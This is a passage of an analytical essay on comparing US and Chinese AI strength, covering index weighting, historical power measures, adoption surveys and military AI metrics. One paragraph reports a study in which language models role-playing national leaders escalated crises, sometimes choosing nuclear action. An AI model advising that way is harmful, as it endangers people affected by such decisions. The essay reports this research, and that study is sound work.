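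Four senior members of Stanford's team each proposed weights, and the index used the medians. The weights partly reflected how good the data was. The team members thought education and responsible AI were important but gave them low weights because the figures covered too few countries. They also gave infrastructure a lower weight because they had no data on data centres.

Some of the weights are odd. Internet download speed counted for 3.7% of the total, about as much as notable models or private investment. Having a national AI strategy counted for 4.4%, so a country with neither a strategy nor any notable models would have gained more points by publishing a strategy than by matching America's output of models.

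*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and cut some indicators. AI Spectrum India's list of pillars for this edition includes talent but not education or diversity. China's score fell from 40.17 to 36.95, but because of these changes, the fall may not reflect a real decline. The Chinese institute, using its own 41 indicators, found the opposite trend, with the American lead shrinking from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 in 2024 and 17.95 in 2025.

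Harvard's Belfer Center publishes another index, which covers five technologies. Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, give these weights for AI:

| Pillar | Weight | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Private funding for AI |
| Human capital | 20% | AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15% | Notable machine-learning models |
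| Computing power | 15% | Supercomputers on the TOP500 list |
| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband subscriptions per head |
| Accuracy of top models | 10% | Combined win rates of leading models across a set of tests |
| Global player | 2.5% | Part in AI summits, agreements and initiatives |
| Regulatory | 2.5% | AI-related laws passed from 2016 to 2023 |

This index puts the United States first in AI, with China and Europe roughly tied behind it. Several of its indicators are only loosely related to what they are supposed to measure. The number of people online is a weak measure of the quality of a developer's training data, and a list of supercomputers leaves out most of the data centres where companies train AI. Chinese operators have also largely stopped submitting machines to the TOP500, which may be why the index finds China no stronger than Europe in computing power. Rosenbach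 and colleagues acknowledge that publications and supercomputers are poor substitutes, but they use the TOP500 because better estimates of computing power mostly cover only the United States and China.

The data is also old. The index came out in June 2025 but relies mainly on data from 2023, before developers released the first reasoning models. Analysts measure the lead in AI in months, so a ranking based on two-year-old data reflects past standings more than current ones.

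### Changing the winner by changing the weights

Suppose country A has better models and more computing power than country B, but B uses AI more widely. The table shows their scores on three indicators, then their totals under different weights.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 90 | 60 |
| Computing power | 80 | 50 |
| Adoption | 40 | 90 |
| Total with equal weights | 70 | 67 |
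| Total with 30% for models, 30% for computing power and 40% for adoption | 67 | 69 |

Raising the weight on adoption from a third to 40% puts B ahead. A leads by 30 points on each of the other two indicators and trails by 50 on adoption, so B overtakes A once the weight on adoption passes 37.5%, however the rest is split between models and computing power. Nobody could tell from evidence whether the right weight is 33% or 40%.

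Stanford HAI's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* and the Belfer Center's website both let users set their own weights. This makes the judgement visible, but it doesn't help anyone decide which weights are right. The choice may not matter much for the United States and China. The Chinese institute ranked China second on all five of its main dimensions, and if the United States was first on each, no set of positive weights would have put China ahead. Different weights could still change the size of the gap, or the order further down Stanford's 2023 table, where only nine points separated third place from tenth.

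Adding a country to an index can also reverse the order of two others, even when nothing about them has changed. Suppose country A has 100 patents and country B has 200, while A scores 100 on investment and B scores 60. Patents are scored in proportion to the highest count, which gets 100. If B has the most, it scores 100 on patents and A scores 50, so with equal weights B leads by 80 to 75. If a country with 1,000 patents but little investment is then added, A's patent score falls to 10 and B's to 20, and A leads by 55 to 40.

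The same formula can make a growing country look weaker. Chinese private investment in AI rose by 60% between 2023 and 2025, from $7.76 billion to $12.41 billion, but American investment more than quadrupled. China's score on that indicator would therefore have fallen from about 12 to 4. An index builder can avoid this by fixing the top and bottom of each scale in advance, but then has to decide where to set them.

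### Papers, patents and investment

Stanford's index has four separate indicators for journal papers, conference papers and the citations of each. In the 2024 edition, these made up 11.8% of the total. Submissions to conferences on responsible AI made up another 5.7%, so academic papers determined more than a sixth of a country's score. A country with many universities therefore gets credit several times for the same strength. Stanford's team kept the weight on responsible AI low partly because of this overlap.

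Indicators can be correlated without counting the same thing twice. Rosenbach and colleagues found that many of their indicators rise with GDP per head, and argue that richer countries really are better at technology. That argument is reasonable if each indicator adds something useful, as computing power and skilled engineers both do, but counting a paper's citations as well as the paper itself adds less.

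Rankings of the United States and China disagree partly because they give different weight to research papers. MoneyWeek's *China takes the lead in the global AI tech race* contrasts the Belfer index, which puts the United States first in all five technologies, with a tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that puts China well ahead in crucial areas. The Australian tracker counts influential research papers. The Belfer index uses some of the same data, but publications make up only a fifth of its AI score.

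Patents show how far volume can differ from quality. China holds 74.2% of the world's AI patents, but American patents receive more than half of all citations from later patents, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, a summary of Stanford's 2026 figures. If both figures describe the same patents, the average American patent receives at least 2.9 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. Even this comparison probably overstates the quality of American patents, because American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know about, and they may be more likely to know about American ones. A patent count also misses methods that companies keep secret or publish freely, which include many of the important advances in language models.

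Stanford's investment figures cover only private funding for AI start-ups. They leave out what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on data centres from their own profits, as well as Chinese government guidance funds, which mix public money with money from other investors. Rosenbach and colleagues put these funds at $2.16 billion for AI in 2023. If that were added to Stanford's figure for China, the American total that year would be 6.8 times China's instead of 8.7 times, which is still a large lead.

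Ratios can also mislead. The Chinese institute says that leading Chinese models are on average 30.4% more efficient than American ones, defining efficiency as a model's score on an intelligence index divided by its training compute. Smaller models nearly always do well on this measure because scores rise much more slowly than compute. If a developer doubles its compute, keeps the same methods, and raises the score from 50 to 55, efficiency falls by 45% even though the larger model is better. The institute's figure could therefore reflect better methods or just smaller training runs.

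### When one missing part spoils the rest

An index, like an average of a model's abilities, lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A country that scored 100 for talent and 0 for computing power would get the same average as one that scored 50 for both, but the first country couldn't train a large model. In a milder case, Rosenbach and colleagues write that limited computing power is holding back India and Brazil despite their strengths in people and data, yet their formula still gives both countries full credit for those strengths.

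A geometric average would penalise the missing part more than an arithmetic average does. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric average in 2010, so that a long life expectancy no longer fully made up for poor schooling. For AI, the right formula depends on what a country can get from abroad. A Brazilian company can rent chips and download an open-weight model, so Brazil's shortage of computing power matters less than a geometric average would suggest. The shortage would matter much more if a foreign government cut off access to both.

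### An older attempt to measure power

Political scientists ran into these problems long before AI. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the Correlates of War project developed to study conflict, averages a country's share of the world total in six categories:

CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel + energy use + military spending + military personnel) / 6

In 2007 the index gave China 19.9% of the world's capability and the United States 14.2%. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* finds this implausible because the US Navy was still operating in disputed parts of the South China Sea more than a decade after China had supposedly caught up.

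Half of CINC's categories count people, so a populous country scores well even if most of its people are poor. Steel also has an outsized effect. China now makes more than half of the world's steel, which alone would add about nine percentage points to its score.

Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that such measures count a country's assets and ignore its costs. A large population produces a lot, but it also consumes a lot, and the government has to police and protect it. An inefficient army or factory uses up more resources to get the same result. What counts in a rivalry is what remains after these costs, which Beckley calls net resources. Nobody can measure them directly, so he uses a simple substitute that the economic historian Paul Bairoch had suggested in the 1970s:

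power = GDP × GDP per head = GDP² / population

GDP represents the size of a country's economy, and GDP per head represents its efficiency. If two countries have the same GDP but one has twice the population, the more populous country gets half the efficiency score.

Angus Maddison's historical estimates put China's economy in 1870 at 1.9 times the size of Britain's, but Britain's output per head at six times China's. By Beckley's formula, Britain was about 3.2 times as powerful as China. That fits the history better than total output does, since Britain had defeated China in two wars by then.

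Beckley tested the idea in three ways. He studied long rivalries in which one country led in gross resources and the other in net resources, including Britain and China, Japan and China, Germany and Russia, and the United States and the Soviet Union. He then compared how well different measures predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over 200 years. Finally, he repeated statistical studies from leading journals with his measure in place of the usual ones. His formula predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross measures and improved the fit of most of the published studies. He concludes that America's lead over other countries is much larger than people usually assume.

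The published studies are the weaker support, because a better fit to existing data doesn't guarantee better predictions of new cases. A formula based only on economic size and efficiency also can't account for how much each side cares about winning. The United States lost in Vietnam despite an enormous advantage on this measure.

The formula is also very sensitive to how economists convert currencies. In 2024 the American economy produced about $29 trillion and China's about $19 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the United States almost ten times as powerful by this formula. Adjusting for China's lower prices raises its GDP to about $38 trillion and cuts the American advantage to 2.4 to 1. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of Beckley's book on American power, notes that China's economy had overtaken America's by 2014 on the price-adjusted measure.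 Both conversions are relevant to a rivalry, since market rates are better for comparing what each country can buy abroad and adjusted prices are better for comparing what it can pay for at home, such as soldiers' wages.

Other researchers traced CINC's problem to how it combines its data. In 2019, Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found that a ratio of CINC scores was barely better than guessing at predicting the outcomes of military disputes. When they used machine learning to combine the same data more flexibly, the predictions became much better. The figures for population, steel and soldiers did contain useful information, but averaging six shares with equal weights lost most of it.

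Both criticisms of CINC apply to AI indices. Counts of papers, patents and internet users favour populous countries, as CINC does. Dividing by population overcorrects. Luxembourg came first on Stanford's per-head ranking for 2023, with 46.84 points to America's 27.29. Beckley's multiplication is a compromise between total and average, and he could test it against the outcomes of past wars. AI indices have no comparable record of outcomes, so nobody can yet show that a country with 78 points will do better at anything than one with 60. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns that rankings and dashboards can give false confidence, and untested scores reported to two decimal places are a good example.

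### Ding's case for adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI bring their main benefits when they spread through the whole economy. This takes decades, and the country that adopts them most widely gains more than the one that invents them. Ding thinks the usual view, that a country rises by inventing important technologies first and dominating the new industries that result, may hold for technologies with narrow uses but not for general-purpose ones.

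Ding's best evidence comes from the late nineteenth century. Germany led the most advanced science-based industry of the time, making most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economic power. He attributes this to machine tools and mechanised production, which American firms spread from one industry to another. The United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and agreed common standards for parts, although it did not have the best scientists.

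Electricity was just as slow to spread. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They did not provide more than half until around 1919.

The argument depends on only a few historical cases, and the United States had other advantages, such as a huge domestic market and abundant resources. But the mechanism is plausible and explains why an early lead in invention often brings less than people expect.

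The argument also doesn't imply that China is ahead. Ding himself has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, and that the usual innovation rankings therefore overstate its position. Some American commentators think China is ahead, because its government promotes AI in factories and public services while American companies pursue human-level general AI. The disagreement is partly about facts, so surveys of adoption ought to help settle it.

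### How many people use AI?

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington think tank, compares three surveys and finds that they contradict one another.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI at work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
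| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Depending on the survey, China is 18 points ahead, level or 11 points behind. The surveys have different dates, but they differ mainly in what they counted. An organisation can use AI when only a few of its employees do, so the share of organisations using AI will usually be much higher than the share of people using it.

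The McKinsey figures probably describe individual respondents, because each figure adds together those who used AI only for work and those who used it for both work and personal purposes. In Greater China, these groups were 25% and 31% of respondents. In North America, they were 15% and 42%. The totals are almost the same, but respondents in North America were more likely to use AI outside work as well.

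Microsoft's percentages also don't account for population size. CSIS calculates that they imply about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. China would have 2.6 times as many users, despite a smaller share of its people using AI. The number of users may matter more to a company selling advertisements, but the share is a better guide to how far AI has changed an economy. Microsoft's estimates are based on adjusted data from its own products, so they are likely to be less accurate in China, where people mostly use Chinese apps.

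The definition of "using AI" can affect an adoption figure even more than the country does. The US Census Bureau found that 5.4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in February 2024, only months before SAS published its American figure of 65%. The gap between these two figures is more than three times the gap SAS found between China and the United States. SAS surveyed decision-makers in larger organisations and asked about generative AI in general, whereas the Census Bureau surveyed firms of all sizes, including many small ones, and asked about recent use in production.

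Surveys also give little information about how deeply organisations use AI. A bank whose staff sometimes draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its loan applications. SAS did ask about this, and the United States was slightly ahead in the share of organisations that had fully implemented generative AI. If Ding is right that the gains come after firms reorganise their work, depth matters more than the number of organisations using AI. China's 18-point lead in the SAS survey is therefore weak evidence of an economic advantage.

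### Robots, downloads and revenue

Physical machines are easier to count than users. CSIS reports that China had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024 and the United States had 393,700. China accounted for 54% of that year's installations worldwide, according to CIW. In 2025, China shipped 88.7% of the world's humanoid robots, according to 刘, though the world market was probably below 20,000 machines.

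Part of China's lead in factory automation comes from the size of its manufacturing sector. If China has about 100 million manufacturing workers and the United States about 13 million, China has roughly 200 robots for every 10,000 workers and the United States about 300. Estimates that define China's manufacturing workforce more narrowly put China ahead per worker too. Robot counts are also an uncertain measure of AI, since many factory robots repeat a programmed movement and need no AI. A large stock of robots could become a bigger advantage if better AI models let the robots do more varied work.

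Chinese models lead American ones in downloads and in the number of new models that other developers have built from them, according to the Chinese institute. This is good evidence that developers around the world like China's open-weight models. But download counts can include repeated downloads of a model that a developer never uses, and they exclude people who pay to use Claude or GPT online.

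Adoption of a country's models also differs from adoption within that country. CSIS notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. A survey of American companies would count this as American adoption, but a ranking of developers would credit it to China. Both results are right, because the United States gains from the better service and Alibaba gains influence over the tools other companies use.

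Revenue shows that customers value a product enough to pay for it, which downloads and surveys can't show. It is also a good measure of which developers can pay for their next model. But it is a poor measure of how much work AI does in each country, because it undercounts Chinese use. The Chinese institute reports that leading Chinese models cost about a quarter as much per token as similar American ones, so a Chinese developer would have to process about four times as much text to earn the same revenue. Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers pay the developer nothing.

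Stock-market values are further removed from use because they reflect investors' expectations. According to CSIS, the Chinese technology companies Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion in January 2026, less than Tesla alone, at $1.46 trillion. The difference gives American companies a real advantage in raising money, but it would shrink if investors decided they had been too optimistic about AI.

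### Could the frontier outrun adoption?

The main reply to Ding is that AI may improve too quickly for his historical cases to apply. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, while a company can switch to a better AI model in an afternoon. CSIS notes that Microsoft calls AI the fastest-spreading general-purpose technology in history. If future models can do whole jobs with little supervision, firms may not need to reorganise their work first. Some uses, such as finding flaws in a rival's software, need only a few skilled users.

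Suppose a country's gain from AI is the share of its economy that uses AI multiplied by the gain for each user. If 20% of the economy uses AI in the country with the better models and 50% does in its rival, the better models have to be worth 2.5 times as much to each user for the two countries to gain equally.

Suppose a model's value rises in proportion to the length of task it can do. At the recent rate of progress, a model with an eight-month lead can do tasks about 3.6 times as long, which is more than the required factor of 2.5. A three-month lead, the best estimate for December 2026, means tasks only about 1.6 times as long. For a three-month lead to reach 2.5, task length would have to double about every ten weeks, nearly twice as fast as it recently has. That might happen if AI takes over much of AI research. Otherwise, Ding's argument holds in this example.

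The example assumes a large difference in adoption, which the surveys don't clearly support. SAS found that Chinese organisations were 1.3 times as likely as American ones to use generative AI, so a three-month lead worth a factor of 1.6 would outweigh that difference. On Microsoft's figures, the United States has both the better models and the larger share of users.

But for users whose tasks are short, a model's usefulness may grow more slowly than the length of the tasks it can do. If each doubling of task length makes a model only 20% more useful, a three-month lead would make it about 14% more useful, which is less than even the modest Chinese advantage in the SAS survey.

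## How can military AI be compared?

National indices and adoption surveys don't measure how much AI would help a country in a war. Armed forces use many kinds of AI, for jobs as different as spotting missile launchers and scheduling cargo ships. Each job needs its own test, and even a good test can mislead once an enemy tries to defeat the system.

### Four uses, four kinds of success

Software that recognises targets in images can be compared on recall, the share of real targets it flags, and precision, the share of flagged objects that are real targets. Suppose a system examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. If it flags 90% of the launchers and 1% of the other vehicles, it finds 90 launchers and raises 999 false alarms. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only about 8%, so analysts have to discard about 11 false alarms for every launcher they find.

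In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose measuring precision and recall with degraded sensors and under electronic attack, because accuracy in a laboratory is a poor predictor of accuracy in battle. The training data also has to suit the task. They describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

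Military AI needs computing hardware that fits where it will be used. *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an Air Force laboratory that wanted to install AI on the U-2 spy plane. The programme office said the plane had no processing space available, but officials inspected it themselves and found one obsolete computing area they could use.

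Jamming can cut a drone's radio link to its pilot or block its satellite navigation. One remedy is a small onboard vision model that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone for the last part of the flight. A useful score is the share of flights that hit their target under a given kind of jamming. The model's speed matters as much as its accuracy, since a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in the half second that a slow model takes to process one picture.

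In logistics, a better system delivers more supplies on time or produces a workable plan sooner. The better plan can depend on what the enemy does. Suppose one plan delivers 100 tonnes if a bridge stays open and 40 if the enemy destroys it, while another delivers 85 tonnes if the bridge stays open and 75 if it doesn't. The first plan delivers more on average only if the chance of losing the bridge is below 30%. A planning program that always finds the most efficient route could therefore do worse in war than a cruder one that keeps alternatives open.

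General models help staff officers summarise reports, search documents and compare courses of action. This work is the hardest to score, because a fluent summary can still leave out the most important fact. A more capable model may also not be a better adviser. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the danger. Those models are now old, and a simulated crisis may not predict how officers would use a model's advice, but mathematics and programming tests don't measure a model's tendency to escalate.

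| Use | Possible score | Data | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets | Precision and recall | Labelled images of particular equipment, in varied weather and camouflage | Data centre for satellite images, or a computer on a vehicle or aircraft |
| Guiding drones | Hits per 100 flights under jamming | Video from similar drones over similar ground | Small, light, low-power board |
| Logistics | Tonnes delivered on time | Accurate records of stocks, vehicles and routes | Often ordinary servers |
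| Staff work | Errors and omissions that experts find | General text plus military documents | Usually a data centre, on a secure network |

These scores measure different things in different units, so adding them would not make sense. An analyst could rescale them all to run from 0 to 100, but the weight each should get would depend on the war. Logistics would count for more in a long campaign overseas than in a short border clash.

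Some of the abilities also depend on one another, so improving a military's strongest ability helps little while its weakest remains poor. If a military identifies targets correctly 90% of the time and 20% of its drones get through jamming, 18% of its flights reach a real target. Improving identification to 99% raises that to about 20%, while getting 40% of the drones through raises it to 36%.

### Counting the Pentagon's projects

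Since performance is hard to measure, governments and researchers often count projects instead. In April 2021 the US Defense Department identified 685 AI projects, a figure that GAO published in 2022. The Army had 232, the Navy 215, the Air Force and Space Force together 80, and the Marine Corps 33. Other parts of the department had the remaining 125. Research and development budgets funded 602 of the projects, and procurement budgets, which cover equipment purchases, funded only 83.

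The total left out all classified projects and everything funded from the operations and maintenance budget, because computers could not read the budget documents for either. Officials could not estimate how many projects were missing. The inventory also didn't show each project's purpose or how much of its cost went to AI.

A companion GAO audit describes the 685 as "project and line item accounts" that include AI-related activities, so they don't correspond exactly to projects. AI is usually part of another system, so an account might cover a large radar programme with a little AI in it, or several separate AI efforts. GAO surveyed 39 organisations in the department and found no consistent definition of AI or method of tracking it. The inventory used three categories (core AI, AI enabled and AI enabling), but GAO left their definitions out of its public report because they were sensitive.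 The Army's lead over the Air Force could therefore reflect secrecy or bookkeeping as easily as a difference in effort.

The department has since tried to fix some of this. It issued common AI terms in 2023 and later gave the White House budget office a plan for tracking its AI investments, which led GAO to close its recommendation on the inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) used a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. Nothing suggests that this list counts the same thing as the 2021 one, so the lower number doesn't mean the Pentagon has cut its AI work by two-thirds.

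The public is unlikely to get a better count soon. Most federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses, and in the 2025 inventory the health department reported 447 active uses and NASA 425, according to GovExec (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. In November 2026, after President Trump ordered a new name for the Pentagon's AI office, experts urged the office to release the kind of information it used to supply, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

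### Reading China's contracts

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes no comparable inventory, so researchers look at what it buys. The largest public study of its AI contracts is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to collect 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and checked a sample by hand.

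Of these notices, 2,090 gave a price, for a total of $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year, so these contracts are much more likely to be a small part of the PLA's AI spending than most of it. The dataset has no classified contracts, and work that a state laboratory does on its own budget might never produce a public notice.

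The Chinese total is not directly comparable to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center's investment of about $610 million in a set of AI initiatives between 2019 and 2021, although the amounts look similar. The American figure covers one office, while the Chinese figure covers the published and priced contracts of a whole military. The two also cover different years, and a dollar's worth of yuan buys more engineering in China than a dollar does in the United States.

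Trends over time are only slightly more reliable. CSET's data is missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so the fairest comparison is between the last eight months of each year. Between those periods, the number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 to 1,249, and their value rose 12.5%. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. The eightfold difference between that figure and the newer study's 2,857 is not a reliable measure of growth, because the newer study covers two years instead of one and has a different sample.

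The contracts are more useful for showing who supplies the PLA. The individual suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. This information is useful to an official deciding whom to sanction, but it doesn't show how well the suppliers' products work.

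Requests for bids contain more detail about what the military wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. Many were for ways to find American ships and submarines, and one was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The researchers found no requests for major weapons, and the study excludes classified documents.

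Probasco and colleagues also decided not to count requests by technique or military task. Some requests were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks, so totals would have looked more precise than the evidence allowed. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. A request for a submarine-tracking system is good evidence that the PLA wants one, and may also suggest that it doesn't have one yet.

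### Effort and effect

Contracts and budgets measure what a military spends on AI, not how well the resulting systems work. Failed projects cost money too, and a slow contractor can cost more than a good one. Of the 13 federal AI acquisitions that GAO examined for its 2026 audit, agencies have since retired three, all of them civilian. One of these, software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, never went into regular use. A count of AI contracts would still include all three. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so the failure rate may not be typical.

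Spending is an especially poor guide to how good an army's software is. Once a target-recognition model works, it can be copied to a thousand more drones for little more than the cost of the hardware. An army that downloads a free model and trains it on its own video may get more from a few engineers than a rival gets from a large contract.

User counts come closer to measuring effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of Pentagon personnel using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million about six months later, but that it was unclear whether the work they produced was any good. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered monthly reports on "AI deployment velocity metrics" for the department's main AI projects, according to Air University. Deployment speed is worth knowing, but a military could deploy a poor system quickly. To measure effect, it would have to compare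 units that have the system with similar units that don't, on a task with a known right answer or in a realistic exercise.

### Do weapons need the biggest models?

American export controls treat computing power as the key to military AI. Gupta and Reddie call this the "LLM Mirage", the belief that danger grows with the computing power used to train large language models (LLMs). They say it appeals to officials because chips are physical goods that governments can count and license, while intentions and uses are hard to observe. For example, a 2023 order by President Biden cited chemical and biological weapons and hacking as the dangers, but set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations.

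They argue that a country can get around such a threshold in two ways. It can train strong general models more efficiently on chips it is allowed to buy, as DeepSeek did with R1. Or it can build small models for a single military task. Ukraine's forces, for example, run vision models on Nvidia boards called Jetson Orins. These models have millions of parameters, while large language models typically have billions. Gupta and Reddie say the boards have about one-fourteenth the power of an H200, a data-centre chip covered by American export rules.

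A small model can matter a great deal if it lowers the cost of destroying a target. Suppose a $1,000 drone hits a vehicle once in five flights, so each hit costs $5,000. If a $200 board running a small model raises the success rate to three in five, each hit costs $2,000. Both costs are small compared with a $3 million vehicle, but the lower one lets the same budget destroy two and a half times as many vehicles. Gupta and Reddie conclude that a rival doesn't need to match American data centres to threaten American ships and aircraft, so a lead in large models doesn't guarantee a lead in weapons.

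The argument is convincing for drones and target recognition, but it has gaps. A dataset of destroyers is evidence of interest in a weapon, but it doesn't show that the weapon works. The Jetson boards are also an American company's product, so an army that uses them still depends on foreign chips, though cheap and widely available ones. Small models suit only some military work. The Chinese requests that Probasco and colleagues studied include large models that combine video, speech, text and code, and they also found evidence that the PLA wants advanced American-designed chips. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses PLA procurement documents to argue for restrictions on those chips.

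### The case for general models

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI take nearly the opposite view from Gupta and Reddie. They accept that specialised models are already changing warfare, but expect general models to have the greatest effect because they could speed up science, planning and coordination. They ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at today's pace, and submarines the US Navy designed to stay hidden for decades might no longer be safe. A small model on a drone could not have that effect. The scenario is an illustration, though, and the tenfold speed-up is an assumption.

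There is better evidence that armed forces already rely on general models. During the 2026 war with Iran, technology specialists worked beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment around the world, and prototyped dozens of apps, including AI bots (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). In August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its AI portal for staff, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). General models are also the leading tools for some kinds of hacking, and the best American models are several months ahead of the best Chinese ones in this area.

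The Maven Smart System, which brings military data and AI tools together, has more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Maven began as a project to recognise objects in images, so its success is evidence for combining specialised and general AI, but it can't show which kind matters more.

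American strategy also gives general models a central place. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior commanders an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It set up seven "pace-setting projects". Of those listed by AFCEA, a defence association, at least three (GenAI.mil, Agent Network and Enterprise Agents) are mainly about general models or agents built on them. The strategy also calls for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, a rule Courtney calls "AI Model Parity" in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*.

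Strategy documents are evidence of what leaders believe, and the user numbers are evidence of adoption, but neither shows that general models have decided a battle. A country's armed forces also may not have access to its best models. Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model in early December 2026, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. If the move went ahead, that model was not available for the Pentagon's classified work.

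The two views are easier to reconcile if we look months ahead. At present, a small model on the drone may decide whether it hits its target. Over the following months, general models could help engineers write the next version of its software, simulate new kinds of jamming and sort the video needed for retraining. A country with better general models could then have better small ones too, provided its engineers get them to the front. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, argues that getting them there matters most, because ideas about AI spread within months and even an excellent model in a data centre doesn't help a unit whose hardware can't run it. The American strategy it quotes treats "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables".

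### From 70% to 6% in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows why the speed of updates matters. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. In a statement to Congress in March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, wrote that the shell hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the shell had not changed, but its hit rate had fallen to 6% because Russia had adapted its jamming.

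Jamming causes the same problem for drones as for Excalibur, which isn't an AI weapon, and AI was one response for drones. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise a drone's success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The improvement depends on conditions, since smoke, nets, decoys and new camouflage can all make a vision model less useful.

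Both armies also found a way around jamming without AI, using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. These drones have no radio link to jam, so a pilot can steer them all the way to the target. The cable limits their range and can snag or break, but where it works, a lead in autonomous guidance gives much less of an advantage.

A test result for a military system should therefore come with a date and a list of the countermeasures it faced. Excalibur's first results would have predicted its later performance well only if Russia had not responded. A more useful measure for a long war is how quickly each side recovers after the other adapts. If a new kind of jamming appears every six weeks, an army that needs a week to respond can operate effectively for five weeks out of six, while an army that needs five weeks can do so for only one.

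### Net assessment

Military analysts use a method called net assessment to compare forces that react to each other. The Pentagon set up an office for it in 1973 under Andrew Marshall, who ran it until 2015. Analysts consider how the two sides would fare against each other in a particular situation, given their doctrine (how they plan to fight), training, supplies, geography and likely countermeasures. They also examine how the balance is changing and differences that a simple count of what each side owns would miss.

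For AI, some of those differences are in personnel. The PLA sees AI advice as a way to make up for weaknesses among its officers, according to Probasco and colleagues. The same software could be more useful to the PLA than to a force with better officers, or more dangerous because fewer officers would notice its mistakes. The American army trains officers in both combat and machine learning, but the Modern War Institute reports that graduates of the army's AI Scholars programme have worse promotion prospects than other officers. If these graduates leave, the army will be slower to adapt its models, and testing the models would not reveal the problem.

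Evidence from past wars supports looking beyond numbers. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle tested how well numerical superiority predicted who won twentieth-century wars. The side with the larger economy won only about six times in ten, and the side with the larger armed forces won about half the time.

The test probably understates how much troop numbers matter. Weak countries seldom fight much stronger ones unless they have some reason to expect success, such as good terrain or a powerful ally, so the most one-sided contests rarely become wars. But it does show that in the wars countries do fight, the number of soldiers predicts the outcome very poorly.

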